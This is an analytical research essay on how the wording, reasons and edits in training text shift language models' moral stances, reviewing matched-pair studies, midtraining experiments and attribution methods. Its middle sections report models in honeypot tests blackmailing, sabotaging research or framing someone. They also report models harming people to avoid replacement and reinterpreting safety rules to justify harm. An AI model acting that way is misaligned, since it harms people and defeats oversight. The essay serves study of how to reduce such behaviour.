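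One task in the 2019 experiments was to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, but one reached 69% because some kinds of hypothesis usually had the same label. After retraining on a mix of original and edited examples, it scored 44%.

The edits also improved classifiers that saw both sentences. A classifier trained on 8,300 ordinary examples got 44.6% right when editors had rewritten the premise. Training on the same number of examples, including edited ones, raised this to 64.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples from 77.8% to 73.5%. Training on 500,000 ordinary examples helped less, reaching 54.3% on the rewritten premises.

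The method can fail if editors keep making the same few kinds of change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) considers texts in which several features bear on the label but editors change only a few of them. For example, if editors always weakened the argument from reliance by deleting the friend's other plans, a model might learn to look for other plans and ignore whether the friend had released the promiser from the promise.

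A language model used to edit training text may change more than the intended feature. If asked to make a stern critique milder, for example, it might infer that a milder critic knew less about the case, and soften the facts as well as the tone. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) proves that when a machine has to infer a text's context before editing it, training on the edits does not guarantee that a model will ignore the edited feature.

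Counterfactually augmented data changes a text's label along with its content. To explain a stance shift, developers need to keep the text's moral verdict the same and vary how the text supports it.

### Ten features of writing about animals

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, used matched pairs to study a moral stance. They built 1,000 pairs of passages about animals in settings such as farms, laboratories and slaughterhouses, with one pair for each combination of 100 topics and ten linguistic features. Each passage was about 140 characters long.

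For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had the feature and another on the 100 that lacked it. They did this with five seeds on each of two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for 200 runs in total. Both were base models, meaning they had not been trained as assistants.

The test used 50 questions adapted from ANIMA, a benchmark of compassion for animals from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). Each question had two prewritten answers. One reached a pro-welfare conclusion, and the other acknowledged the concern for animals but reached a different conclusion, for example that the tradeoff was acceptable. The two answers shared almost all their animal-welfare vocabulary, with an average Jaccard overlap (shared words divided by distinct words across both answers) of 0.94.

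The models didn't have to write anything. Brazilek and Dunn calculated how probable each model found the two answers. If $y_j^+$ is the pro-welfare answer to question $x_j$, $y_j^-$ is its rival, and $n_j^+$ and $n_j^-$ are their lengths in tokens, the preference score is

$$s = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left[\frac{\log p(y_j^+\mid x_j)}{n_j^+} - \frac{\log p(y_j^-\mid x_j)}{n_j^-}\right].$$

Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.774 and Mistral scored 0.594. Llama's score means that a typical token in a pro-welfare answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the competing answer ($e^{0.774} \approx 2.2$). Both models gave the pro-welfare answer a higher per-token probability on 48 of the 50 questions.

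For each feature, the table shows the score after training on passages with it minus the score after training on passages without it. The examples come from pairs of passages about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft.

| Feature | With the feature / without it | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" / "preliminary" | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | "moral duty" / "protocol" | +0.174 | +0.073 |
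| Emotion words | "frightened" / "motionless" | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative stance | "admirable" / neutral account | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | Sequence of events / static description | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Harm intensity | Severe injuries / no distress | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Temporal proximity | "right now" / "years ago" | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Perspective | First person / third person | +0.003 | No significant effect |
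| Concreteness | Sensory detail / abstract description | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | "possibly" / plain statement | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine of the ten effects were statistically significant on Llama, and six on Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position when the text states it, and that describing a scene teaches the model only that scene. They advise people who write about animal welfare to use moral words and avoid hedging.

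A number in the table can be positive even when training made a model less sympathetic to animals. On Llama, the passages with high certainty lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.688, and those with low certainty lowered it to 0.496, so the effect is +0.192 although both scores fell. Only the passages with moral vocabulary, evaluative language, severe harm or plain statements in place of hedges left Llama above its starting score. Developers who saw only the comparison between the versions could easily mistake a feature that reduced the loss of a stance for one that created it.

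#### Chance and the choice of passages

Running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. All nine Llama effects meet this threshold. On Mistral, harm intensity and concreteness meet it, and temporal proximity is borderline.

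Chance variation between training runs therefore probably does not explain the Llama results. But all five seeds used the same 100 passages for each condition and the same 50 questions, so the significance tests cannot show whether another 100 hedged passages would have had the same effect.

The Mistral results give some reason to think that the particular wording of the passages may matter as much as the feature they were meant to isolate. Certainty and hedging are nearly the same feature with the sign reversed, since the low-certainty passage about the shaft also uses words such as "suggests" and "possible". Their effects are fairly similar on Llama, at 0.192 and 0.142 in favour of the assertive versions, but on Mistral they are 0.013 and 0.095. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages are too few to overcome the larger model's stronger starting preferences. That could explain why certainty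 had less effect, but the effects of harm intensity, temporal proximity and concreteness did not shrink.

#### Changes in content

Some pairs change the facts or the argument. In the harm-intensity pair, one animal is bleeding from deep wounds and the other is resting without distress. People have a stronger reason to help an animal in pain, so a model that responds to this difference is not responding to style. The emotion pair replaces a trembling, crying animal with a motionless one that makes sounds.

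The moral-vocabulary pair changes the reason for rescuing the animal. One version describes rescue as a moral duty and neglect as a form of cruelty. The other cites the increased risk of obstruction and contamination in the building if animals are left in the shaft. If training on the first version produces more concern for animals, the cause could be the word "cruelty" or the use of the animal's suffering as a reason to act.

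The certainty pair comes closer to changing only the register. Both versions report sensor data about a trapped animal, and neither says what anyone ought to do. Yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama. This is hard to explain if models learn positions from text that states them, and fits better with the worry that assertive wording can change a moral judgment without giving a reason.

However, the test may favour assertive writing. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers use slightly more declarative sentences and that the competing answers contain more concessions. Training on confident statements could make declarative sentences more probable on any subject, which would raise the preference score without changing the model's view of animals. Brazilek and Dunn argue that the effects are large enough to suggest a real change in stance, but a learned preference for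 declarative sentences could produce effects just as large. A better test would include equal numbers of hesitant pro-welfare answers and confident competing answers.

The ten features do not include the soundness of an argument, and most of the example passages contain no argument. The experiment therefore gives little information about whether better reasons would have changed the models' moral stance more than worse ones.

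### MAGIC and the vocabulary trap

Brazilek and Dunn first tried to answer their question with MAGIC, which differentiates through a whole training run. As they increased the dataset in stages from 100 to 1,000 pairs, the estimated effects of the features shrank towards zero, and the effects that had seemed most important changed sign between versions. Checks that left out subsets of the data gave different results with different seeds, and some calculations with one seed produced absurdly large numbers.

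Their explanation is that two passages that differ in one feature have nearly the same gradient, so the noise from the order of training is much larger than the difference between their scores. MAGIC had worked in an earlier study of Wikipedia, where each pair consisted of an edit about animal welfare and a random passage on another topic.

This explanation is plausible for individual pairs, but averaging over 1,000 pairs should have removed most of the noise if the errors were independent. More pairs did not make the results clearer, so probably either the errors were not independent or the true effects on those queries were close to zero.

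The queries may have been part of the problem. Brazilek and Dunn applied MAGIC to direct and indirect questions about animal welfare before they developed the test with paired answers. MAGIC might have given clearer results if its query had been the difference in log-probability between two paired answers, much as *Under the Influence* subtracted the scores of paired sentences.

Their second attempt used fine-tuning but measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A model predicted text about animal welfare better after training on passages with moral vocabulary than after training on neutral versions of them. Hedging also seemed to matter, while the other eight features had no clear effect.

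The researchers then wrote new pairs for moral vocabulary and hedging, in which both versions shared at least four words about animal welfare, and the differences almost disappeared. The original passages with moral vocabulary had contained more of the words from the test, such as "cruelty", so training had made the models more likely to predict those words.

The final test avoids this mistake by matching the vocabulary of the two answers, but the training pairs still differ in vocabulary, such as "moral duty" versus "protocol". Matching the answers rules out the explanation that a model prefers one answer because it recognises more of the words, but not the possibility that learning the word "cruelty" changes its preference. Brazilek and Dunn could check this by training on the pairs with matched vocabulary and measuring how much of the +0.174 effect remains.

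### Training on good behaviour, with and without reasons

The passages in *Assert, don't describe* differed more in style than in the reasons they gave. An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to varying the reasons. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They used three scenarios, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across the three.

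The researchers wrote thousands of similar scenarios, collected Claude's answers, and kept only those in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. For another version of the dataset, they added instructions about ethical behaviour before Claude answered, then deleted the instructions before training. Claude behaved acceptably in both versions, but it discussed its values and obligations more when given the instructions. This discussion was part of the visible answer because the researchers had switched off hidden reasoning.

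They also built a dataset in which Claude only gives advice to a person with an ethical dilemma. Finally, Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the relevant part of its constitution. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training.

| Training data | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour, no added instructions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
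| Good behaviour, best added instructions (about 29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same method with more data (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas, without the final rewriting | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Every answer in both sets was a refusal to misbehave, so the fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that something in the answers besides that choice matters. But the answers differed in more than their reasons, and those other differences could explain part of the fall.

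The amount of text is the easiest explanation to reject. The two large datasets were about the same size, and Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. The advice data worked better despite having a tenth as many tokens. The length of individual answers is harder to rule out. Transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, including the scenario, so one dataset could have had much longer answers without a noticeable difference in total size.

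Added information is harder to rule out as an explanation. The most effective instructions told Claude to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers written under them expressed particular values as well as containing more reasoning. The final rewrite of the advice also added content from the constitution. Claude gave some reasons even without added instructions. In a published example, it refused to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The comparison was therefore between smaller and larger amounts of ethical discussion, with some extra moral content in the answers that had more.

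Tone is another possible cause. The best instructions asked Claude to acknowledge uncertainty openly. In a randomly chosen example from the advice data, Claude calls a question about protecting a power grid genuinely difficult and declines to recommend a number. A habit of writing hesitantly might itself make a model less likely to blackmail someone, since the right choice in all three tests was to avoid drastic action. In the animal-welfare study, however, hedged text moved the models away from the intended stance. The effect of a cautious tone may therefore depend on whether the desired judgment is cautious, and developers could not assume that tone would affect judgments about promises in either of these ways.

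To separate these explanations, Kutasov and colleagues could keep the length and hesitant style of the best answers but give reasons that don't fit the scenario. If misbehaviour still fell to 3%, the quality of the reasoning would explain little of the drop.

### Explaining the rules before fine-tuning

Other experiments put the reasons in separate documents rather than in the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model specification, a text that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. They did this during midtraining, before any fine-tuning.

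One experiment used two specifications with the same preferences about cheese. One explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. Two Llama models were each midtrained on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The model trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions in politics.

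Because the fine-tuning data was the same, the difference must have come from the documents. The difference is also in the content of the reasons, and length or sternness would not obviously produce a preference for cheap transport. But the first set of documents presumably used words about affordability far more often, so the models may have learned to associate the assistant with those words without learning from the explanations.

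In *Model Spec Midtraining*, the researchers reportedly kept the value and the preferences in the documents but removed the statement that the value was the reason for the preferences. The model then generalised less well, according to *Training the Model Spec Directly* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the research. That is a weak source, but if it is accurate, this is the closest existing test of whether the link between a reason and a conclusion matters in training.

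Another comparison controlled for length, using three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with values. The amount of training data was the same for each. Both additions reduced misbehaviour in tests where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, so some of the benefit came from giving the model more information of any relevant kind.

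The explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. On one Qwen model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules added and 2% with values added. On a newer Qwen model, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Length cannot explain these differences, but register might, because a passage that explains a value is also written differently from a list of prohibitions.

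OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives a reason to be careful with comparisons that lack this kind of control. The researchers trained one copy of a model on stories and articles in which an AI behaves well, and another on similar texts in which it behaves badly. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. After further training in reasoning, the two copies scored about the same on most tests of chat behaviour, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing attention to AI safety, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If the researchers had trained a model only on the good examples, they might have credited the improvement to the good behaviour.

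In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that worked examples accounted for part of the effect of midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter with several rules or by the lowest price. Midtraining on documents about the charter helped models follow two rules that the later fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of these two rules with the same number of tokens of description, the gain shrank.

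Their results also show that a few contrary examples can reverse a preference. A model was midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same answer. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. When the answer in 164 of those examples followed the lowest price instead of the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Yet the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it. Most conditions used only one seed and the setting is artificial, but the effect is very large.

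In an experiment with matched pairs, a few faulty texts could affect the model more than the feature under study. If 20 of 1,000 hedged critiques accidentally excused the broken promise, developers might attribute the effect of those 20 to hedging. They would need to check the verdict in every text.

### Crossing the argument with the wording

None of these experiments varied how sound an argument was independently of how firmly it was worded. A brief search found no published experiment that did this in training data, although one may exist. *Consistency Is Not Validity* raises the same two possibilities, that better arguments lead to better moral judgments and that training selects for how arguments sound, but it studies them in a model that rewards its own arguments.

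The missing experiment needs four versions of the promise critiques: sound and assertive, sound and hedged, unsound and assertive, and unsound and hedged. Developers would fine-tune a separate copy of the earlier checkpoint on each version and measure the change in support from 0.40.

#### Writing the four versions

Swapping arguments between cases is one way to make them unsound without changing the style. In one case, a friend turned down other plans because she trusted a promise. In another, a man revealed a secret he had promised to keep. In the sound version, the critique of the first case cites the lost plans and the critique of the second cites the betrayed confidence. The unsound version swaps the two critiques, so each relies on a fact that is not true of its case. Both versions contain the same cases, verdicts and arguments, and differ only in which argument goes with which case.

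*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) made a similar exchange in prompts, swapping the explanations between a few worked examples. This usually lowered accuracy, but the loss was small on some datasets, and on one, swapping sometimes raised accuracy slightly. Models can evidently benefit somewhat from an explanation of roughly the right kind even if it belongs to another example. The swaps did not change the models' weights, so training might give a different result.

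Exchanged arguments are obviously unsound, so a model might learn less from them simply because they are confusing, even if it cannot distinguish a good argument from a subtle fallacy. A fuller experiment would also include arguments whose premises are true but do not support the conclusion, written by people who can recognize this flaw. Using several kinds of mistake would avoid the repetitive edits that weaken counterfactually augmented data.

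Varying how firmly a critique is worded needs similar care. Hedging a premise weakens the argument, because "she may have turned down other plans" supports the conclusion less than "she turned down other plans". Hedging the verdict would also give the model a weaker judgment to learn. It is better to change only the comments around the facts and the verdict, for instance from "this plainly matters" to "this seems to matter". Readers who don't know the experiment's purpose could then rate each critique for soundness and firmness. If they rated the assertive critiques as sounder, the two features would still vary together.

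#### Calculating the effects

Suppose the experiment gave these average increases in support:

| | Assertive | Hedged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Unsound argument | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.085 | |

The effect of the argument is the difference between the row averages, $0.16 - 0.13 = 0.03$. The effect of the wording is the difference between the column averages, $0.205 - 0.085 = 0.12$. In these invented figures, assertive wording raised support four times as much as a sound argument did.

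The remaining 0.07 is the increase from critiques with neither advantage. It may come from the verdicts, which are the same in all four versions, or from training on any text of this kind. Developers could test these explanations by adding one version that gives each verdict without an argument and another that consists of unrelated text. The three parts add up to the original shift: $0.07 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.22$.

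A sound argument adds 0.03 here whether the wording is assertive or hedged, so the two features don't interact. If it added 0.06 to hedged critiques and nothing to assertive ones, the average effect would still be 0.03, but the argument would affect the model only when the wording was hedged.

#### How many runs?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the change in support between seeds, and $n$ the number of runs in each of the four cells. Each main effect is the average of two cells minus the average of the other two, so its standard error is

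$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. This gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

If $\sigma = 0.03$, detecting the argument effect of 0.03 takes $2.80^2 \approx 7.8$ runs per cell, which rounds up to eight, or 32 in total. This is a normal approximation, but the number rises to about nine per cell because developers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. The wording effect is four times as large and would need a sixteenth as many runs, so a small experiment could easily detect it and miss the argument effect.

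The assumed value of 0.03 is plausible. If paired runs vary independently, the p-values that Brazilek and Dunn report for Llama imply standard deviations of roughly 0.01 to 0.05 per run. Their preference score is on a different scale from average support, so developers would still need a few trial runs to measure $\sigma$ for their own model.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs. The standard error of its estimate is $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, so detecting an interaction of 0.03 would take 32 runs per cell, or 128 in total. That many runs may still be feasible when each one fine-tunes on 1,000 short critiques.

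More seeds would not make up for having only one set of critiques. If a fresh set for each cell would change the result by a further standard deviation of 0.03, developers should write a new set for every run. This would double the variance per run, so each cell would need 16 runs instead of eight, but the result would apply to critiques of this kind and not just to one collection of them.

The answers used to measure support should also be balanced, with hesitant wording in half of the condemning answers and half of the excusing ones, so that assertive critiques cannot raise the score through style alone.

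The experiment could also be used to test attribution methods. Developers could train another copy of the model on a mixture of the four versions, score every critique, and average the scores for each version. Sound arguments would now appear with both assertive and hedged wording, so the scores could in principle separate the effect of wording from that of soundness. If the effects in the mixture resembled those in the separate runs, an accurate method's scores should differ about four times as much between assertive and hedged critiques as between sound and unsound ones. MAGIC's results on the animal-welfare pairs suggest that this would be difficult for many methods.

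## What does a model learn when it rewards its own moral arguments?

In the matched-pair experiments, researchers chose the content of the training text. A model can also write its own moral arguments, judge which are better, and train on those judgments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind ran such a loop in 2026 for *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They assumed that a model that learns to argue well will also judge well. Their experiment is the closest known case of a model changing its moral judgment through its own arguments.

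### Eight arguments and 56 judgments

The training prompts are moral dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas and translated each into logical statements for a premise, $P$, and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A logic solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then checked that each duty was compatible with the premise but that both together were not. For example, a man who can feed a starving child only by stealing bread can fulfil the duty to feed the child or the duty not to steal, but not both.

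The solver accepted 156 dilemmas. It checks only the translation and cannot express that one duty outweighs the other, for example that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise. The model's own judgments therefore determine which resolutions earn a reward.

The researchers combined each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory) to make 780 prompts. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote eight answers to each prompt from the point of view of the assigned framework. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. Its instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (roughly, whether an argument helps to settle the issue reasonably), but only its overall preference counted. If that preference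 changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

A statistical model turns these results into a strength $s_i$ for each answer:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1.$$

The parameter $\nu$ leaves room for ties. With $\nu = 1.5$, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. The reward $r_i$ subtracts a penalty for length, and the advantage $A_i$ compares the reward with the average for the other seven answers:

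$$r_i = s_i - 0.3\,\frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac17\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight lengths. If an answer has a reward of 0.8 and the answers it is compared with average −0.1, its advantage is 0.9. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The model reasoned before each answer, but the researchers masked this reasoning, so the rewards acted directly only on the visible answer. Each of the 48 training steps used 256 newly written answers.

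### More decisive, but no better at judging

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside its training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flip when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy (siding with whichever party tells the story) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
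| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy in identifying the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was more decisive and its verdicts were more stable, but it still sided with the narrator almost as often as before. It also accepted more framings, but each version of the model scored its own answers, and training may have changed the scoring, so this increase needs a second source of evidence. When the untrained 31-billion-parameter model did the scoring, the rate also rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%. The increase is therefore fairly credible, but the rate itself depends almost entirely on which model scores the answers.

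The 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy on fables runs from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. It reflects variation between fables but not between training runs, because the researchers trained each configuration only once. Two further runs, one using synthetic dilemmas and the other also applying the rewards to the model's reasoning, provide some support for the main pattern. Both had flip rates below 8% and were more sycophantic than the main run, by 4.6 and 3.7 points. All three runs used the same size of model, so a larger one might behave differently.

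Training may have brought out a consistency that the model already had. When the researchers put four worked examples in the original model's prompt, its flip rate fell to 2.1% without any training. Even randomly chosen examples reduced it to 4.3%. In Rosser and Lee's terms, the consistency looks more elicited than taught.

These measures describe how the model reaches its verdicts, not which side it takes, so they don't show a change in stance that we could trace to training data.

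### The spread of "must"

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also measured 101 features of the model's writing, comparing its answers on its second pass through the training prompts with those on its first. Necessity modals such as "must" and "should" increased by 1.01 standard deviations, or 0.26 after adjusting for answer length, which grew from 780 to 1,078 words over the whole run. Because the comparison starts with the first pass, it leaves out any change that had already happened by then.

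The model also wrote "because" and "though" less often and "thus" more often. It had tended to state a claim and then justify it, but now it more often derived an obligation and went on to the next point. It also used words such as "may" and "might" more often, so its new style was not simply dogmatic. Most features moved in the same direction under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in answers to Kantian prompts, so the model seems to have learned a way of arguing more than an ethical theory.

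Novels such as *Les Misérables* contributed little to this register, including the increased use of "must". The run on synthetic dilemmas reproduced 69% of the main run's significant changes, at a median of 92% of their strength.

### Reward attribution

To find out which features the judge had favoured, the researchers used what they call reward attribution. This is a regression of each answer's advantage on a feature of its text, within the group of eight answers to the same prompt:

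$$A_i = c + \beta x_i + e_i.$$

The feature $x_i$ could be, for example, how often "must" appears, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. Necessity modals had the highest slope $\beta$ of any feature, at 0.12. Half of the features that changed consistently in all three runs had a significant slope, and 82% of those with a significant slope moved in the rewarded direction.

Reward attribution shows what the judge rewarded, while training-data attribution estimates which answers changed the model. The two are connected by the training step. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$ immediately changes a query $f$ by about

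$$\eta\,A_i\,\nabla f^\top \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The regression accounts only for $A_i$, but an answer's effect also depends on its gradient product. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 0.9 and a gradient product of 0.1, and another has an advantage of 0.3 and a gradient product of 0.5. Their effects are $0.09\eta$ and $0.15\eta$, so the answer with the smaller advantage moves the query further.

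Answers can change in ways that the reward slopes do not predict. The judge preferred longer answers, with a slope of 0.30, but the penalty reduced this to −0.04. Answers still grew 38% longer. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven, so it cannot limit growth that all eight share. Bullet points also became more common despite a slightly negative slope.

The slope for "must" is also only a correlation, and the judge may have rewarded better arguments that also contained more "musts". On the model's own answers, the judge's overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.94 with its dialectic preference and only 0.53 with its rhetoric preference. The overall preference therefore seems to depend more on substance than on style, but the judge gave all of these preferences in the same reply, and firm wording could have swayed each of them. Developers could test whether "must"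 itself affects the judge, without any training, by adding the word to finished answers or removing it and asking the judge to compare them again.

The judge agreed reasonably well with people when the researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. It gave the same verdict regardless of which argument came first for about two-thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the human preference. But no one checked its verdicts on the model's own arguments against human opinion.

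Training also changed the judge, because it shares its weights with the model that writes the answers. When the judge compared human-written arguments, the share of pairs where its preference flipped when their order was swapped rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, even as the same model's verdicts on dilemmas became more stable. None of the runs used a fixed outside judge, so we can't tell whether "must" spread because the model was judging itself or because any judge of argument quality would have rewarded it.

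### How one round affects the next

An ordinary influence function treats the dataset as fixed, which works for a single round of fine-tuning on 1,000 finished critiques. In a training loop, changing one text in the first round also changes what the model writes in the second.

Suppose the first round produces weights $\theta_1$. With these weights, the model writes a set of texts $D$ with probability $P(D\mid\theta_1)$, and training on $D$ produces the final weights $\theta_2(\theta_1, D)$. If we give one first-round critique a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the expected value of the query is

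$$F(\epsilon) = \sum_D P\big(D\mid\theta_1(\epsilon)\big)\, f\big(\theta_2(\theta_1(\epsilon), D)\big).$$

Both factors depend on $\epsilon$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\epsilon} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\frac{d}{d\epsilon}f\big(\theta_2(\theta_1(\epsilon),D)\big)\right]}_{\text{direct, with } D \text{ held fixed}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[f(\theta_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\!\log P(D\mid\theta_1)^\top\frac{d\theta_1}{d\epsilon}\right]}_{\text{through the generated data}}.$$

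*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) derives this decomposition for any finite number of rounds. The direct term is the average effect of changing the critique and replaying training on the same later texts. The other term accounts for how the new critique changes which texts the model is likely to write.

For example, suppose that in the second round the model writes either firm critiques or mild ones, each with probability 0.5. Training on the firm critiques brings support for the judgment about promises to 0.62, and training on the mild ones brings it to 0.50, so expected support is 0.56. Now suppose that extra weight on a first-round critique raises both results by 0.01 and raises the probability of firm critiques to 0.6. Expected support becomes

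$$0.6 \times 0.63 + 0.4 \times 0.51 = 0.582.$$

The direct effect accounts for 0.010 of the 0.022 increase, and the change in what the model writes accounts for the other 0.012. A method that held the later texts fixed would miss that 0.012, which is more than half of the total. If the direct effect were −0.010 and the other effect stayed the same, the total would be +0.002, and the method would get the sign wrong. Rege proves that such a reversal can occur even when a simple learner chooses between two options over two rounds.

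Knowing how every possible set of later texts would affect the model is not enough to calculate the second term. Rege shows that two systems can agree on all of this, and on how likely each set of texts is now, but differ in how these probabilities respond to a change in the weights. For text that a language model writes, we can calculate the response, because the model gives a probability to every token. Results from the original run can then stand in for those of a changed run if we weight them by

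$$\Lambda = \prod_s \frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(y_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(y_s\mid x_s)},$$

where $\theta_s$ are the original weights when the model wrote answer $y_s$ and $\theta'_s$ are the changed ones.

Rege's proof requires that the learner's weights affect future data only through its answers, not through the choice of prompts or the rewards. The DeepMind loop meets this condition for prompts, which the researchers fixed in advance, but not for rewards, because the model judges its own answers. Rege shows that the effect may be impossible to recover when the weights influence the prompts or rewards in an unknown way. Here we know how the weights influence the rewards, because the judge's verdicts are also text from the model, so their probabilities could be included in the ratio. A fixed outside judge would make this unnecessary.

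The ratio would probably be too noisy for a long run. The DeepMind loop used about 12,000 answers. If a small change in the weights shifted the log-probability of each answer by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total would have a standard deviation of about $0.01\sqrt{12{,}000} \approx 1.1$. A shift of one standard deviation would then multiply or divide the ratio by about three. The model also chose each token from only its 64 most probable options, so a change in the weights could allow a token that had been impossible before. Reweighting the original texts cannot account for that token.

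The direct term may be a good approximation when the learning rate is low. In Rege's two-option problem, the error from ignoring changes in later data shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either option. Halving a low learning rate would therefore cut the error to about a quarter. This result doesn't establish how large the error is for a language model at any particular learning rate.

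### Attribution methods for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewarded outputs, and it is online when the model keeps generating new outputs as it learns. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attribution method for online training with PPO. The method avoids the problem of later data by explaining one round at a time. The outputs within a round are already fixed, so a version of TracIn can score each one's influence on a quantity such as the log-probability of a particular action. In a simple navigation game, the records that most hindered learning tended to have advantages that were far too large or had the wrong sign. A self-judging model that often contradicts itself when the order changes could produce similar errors.

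Hu and colleagues also used their method to speed up training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic. Dropping the outputs with negative scores, roughly half of them, cut the total training time to about a quarter. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. The scores could be evidence of which arguments raised the log-probability of a verdict during step 20, but not of which ones mattered by step 48.

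Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied a similar idea to reasoning. They compared each answer's gradient with the average gradient for a set of human-preferred solutions, and dropped answers whose gradients pointed the other way. This raised exact-match accuracy over ordinary PPO by 3 to 13 percentage points in all 15 comparisons in their main results. To use this method on moral arguments, someone would first have to choose the preferred answers, and the gradient comparison would then measure agreement with that choice. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) saves computation by estimating influence from answers generated in advance. It uses the estimates to choose training data that speeds up learning, not to explain a change that has already happened.

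Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow an output's influence across rounds. If $\Delta$ is the change in the current weights caused by leaving the output out, and $\Delta_0$ is that change at the start of the current round, each training step updates it to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta + B\,\Delta_0.$$

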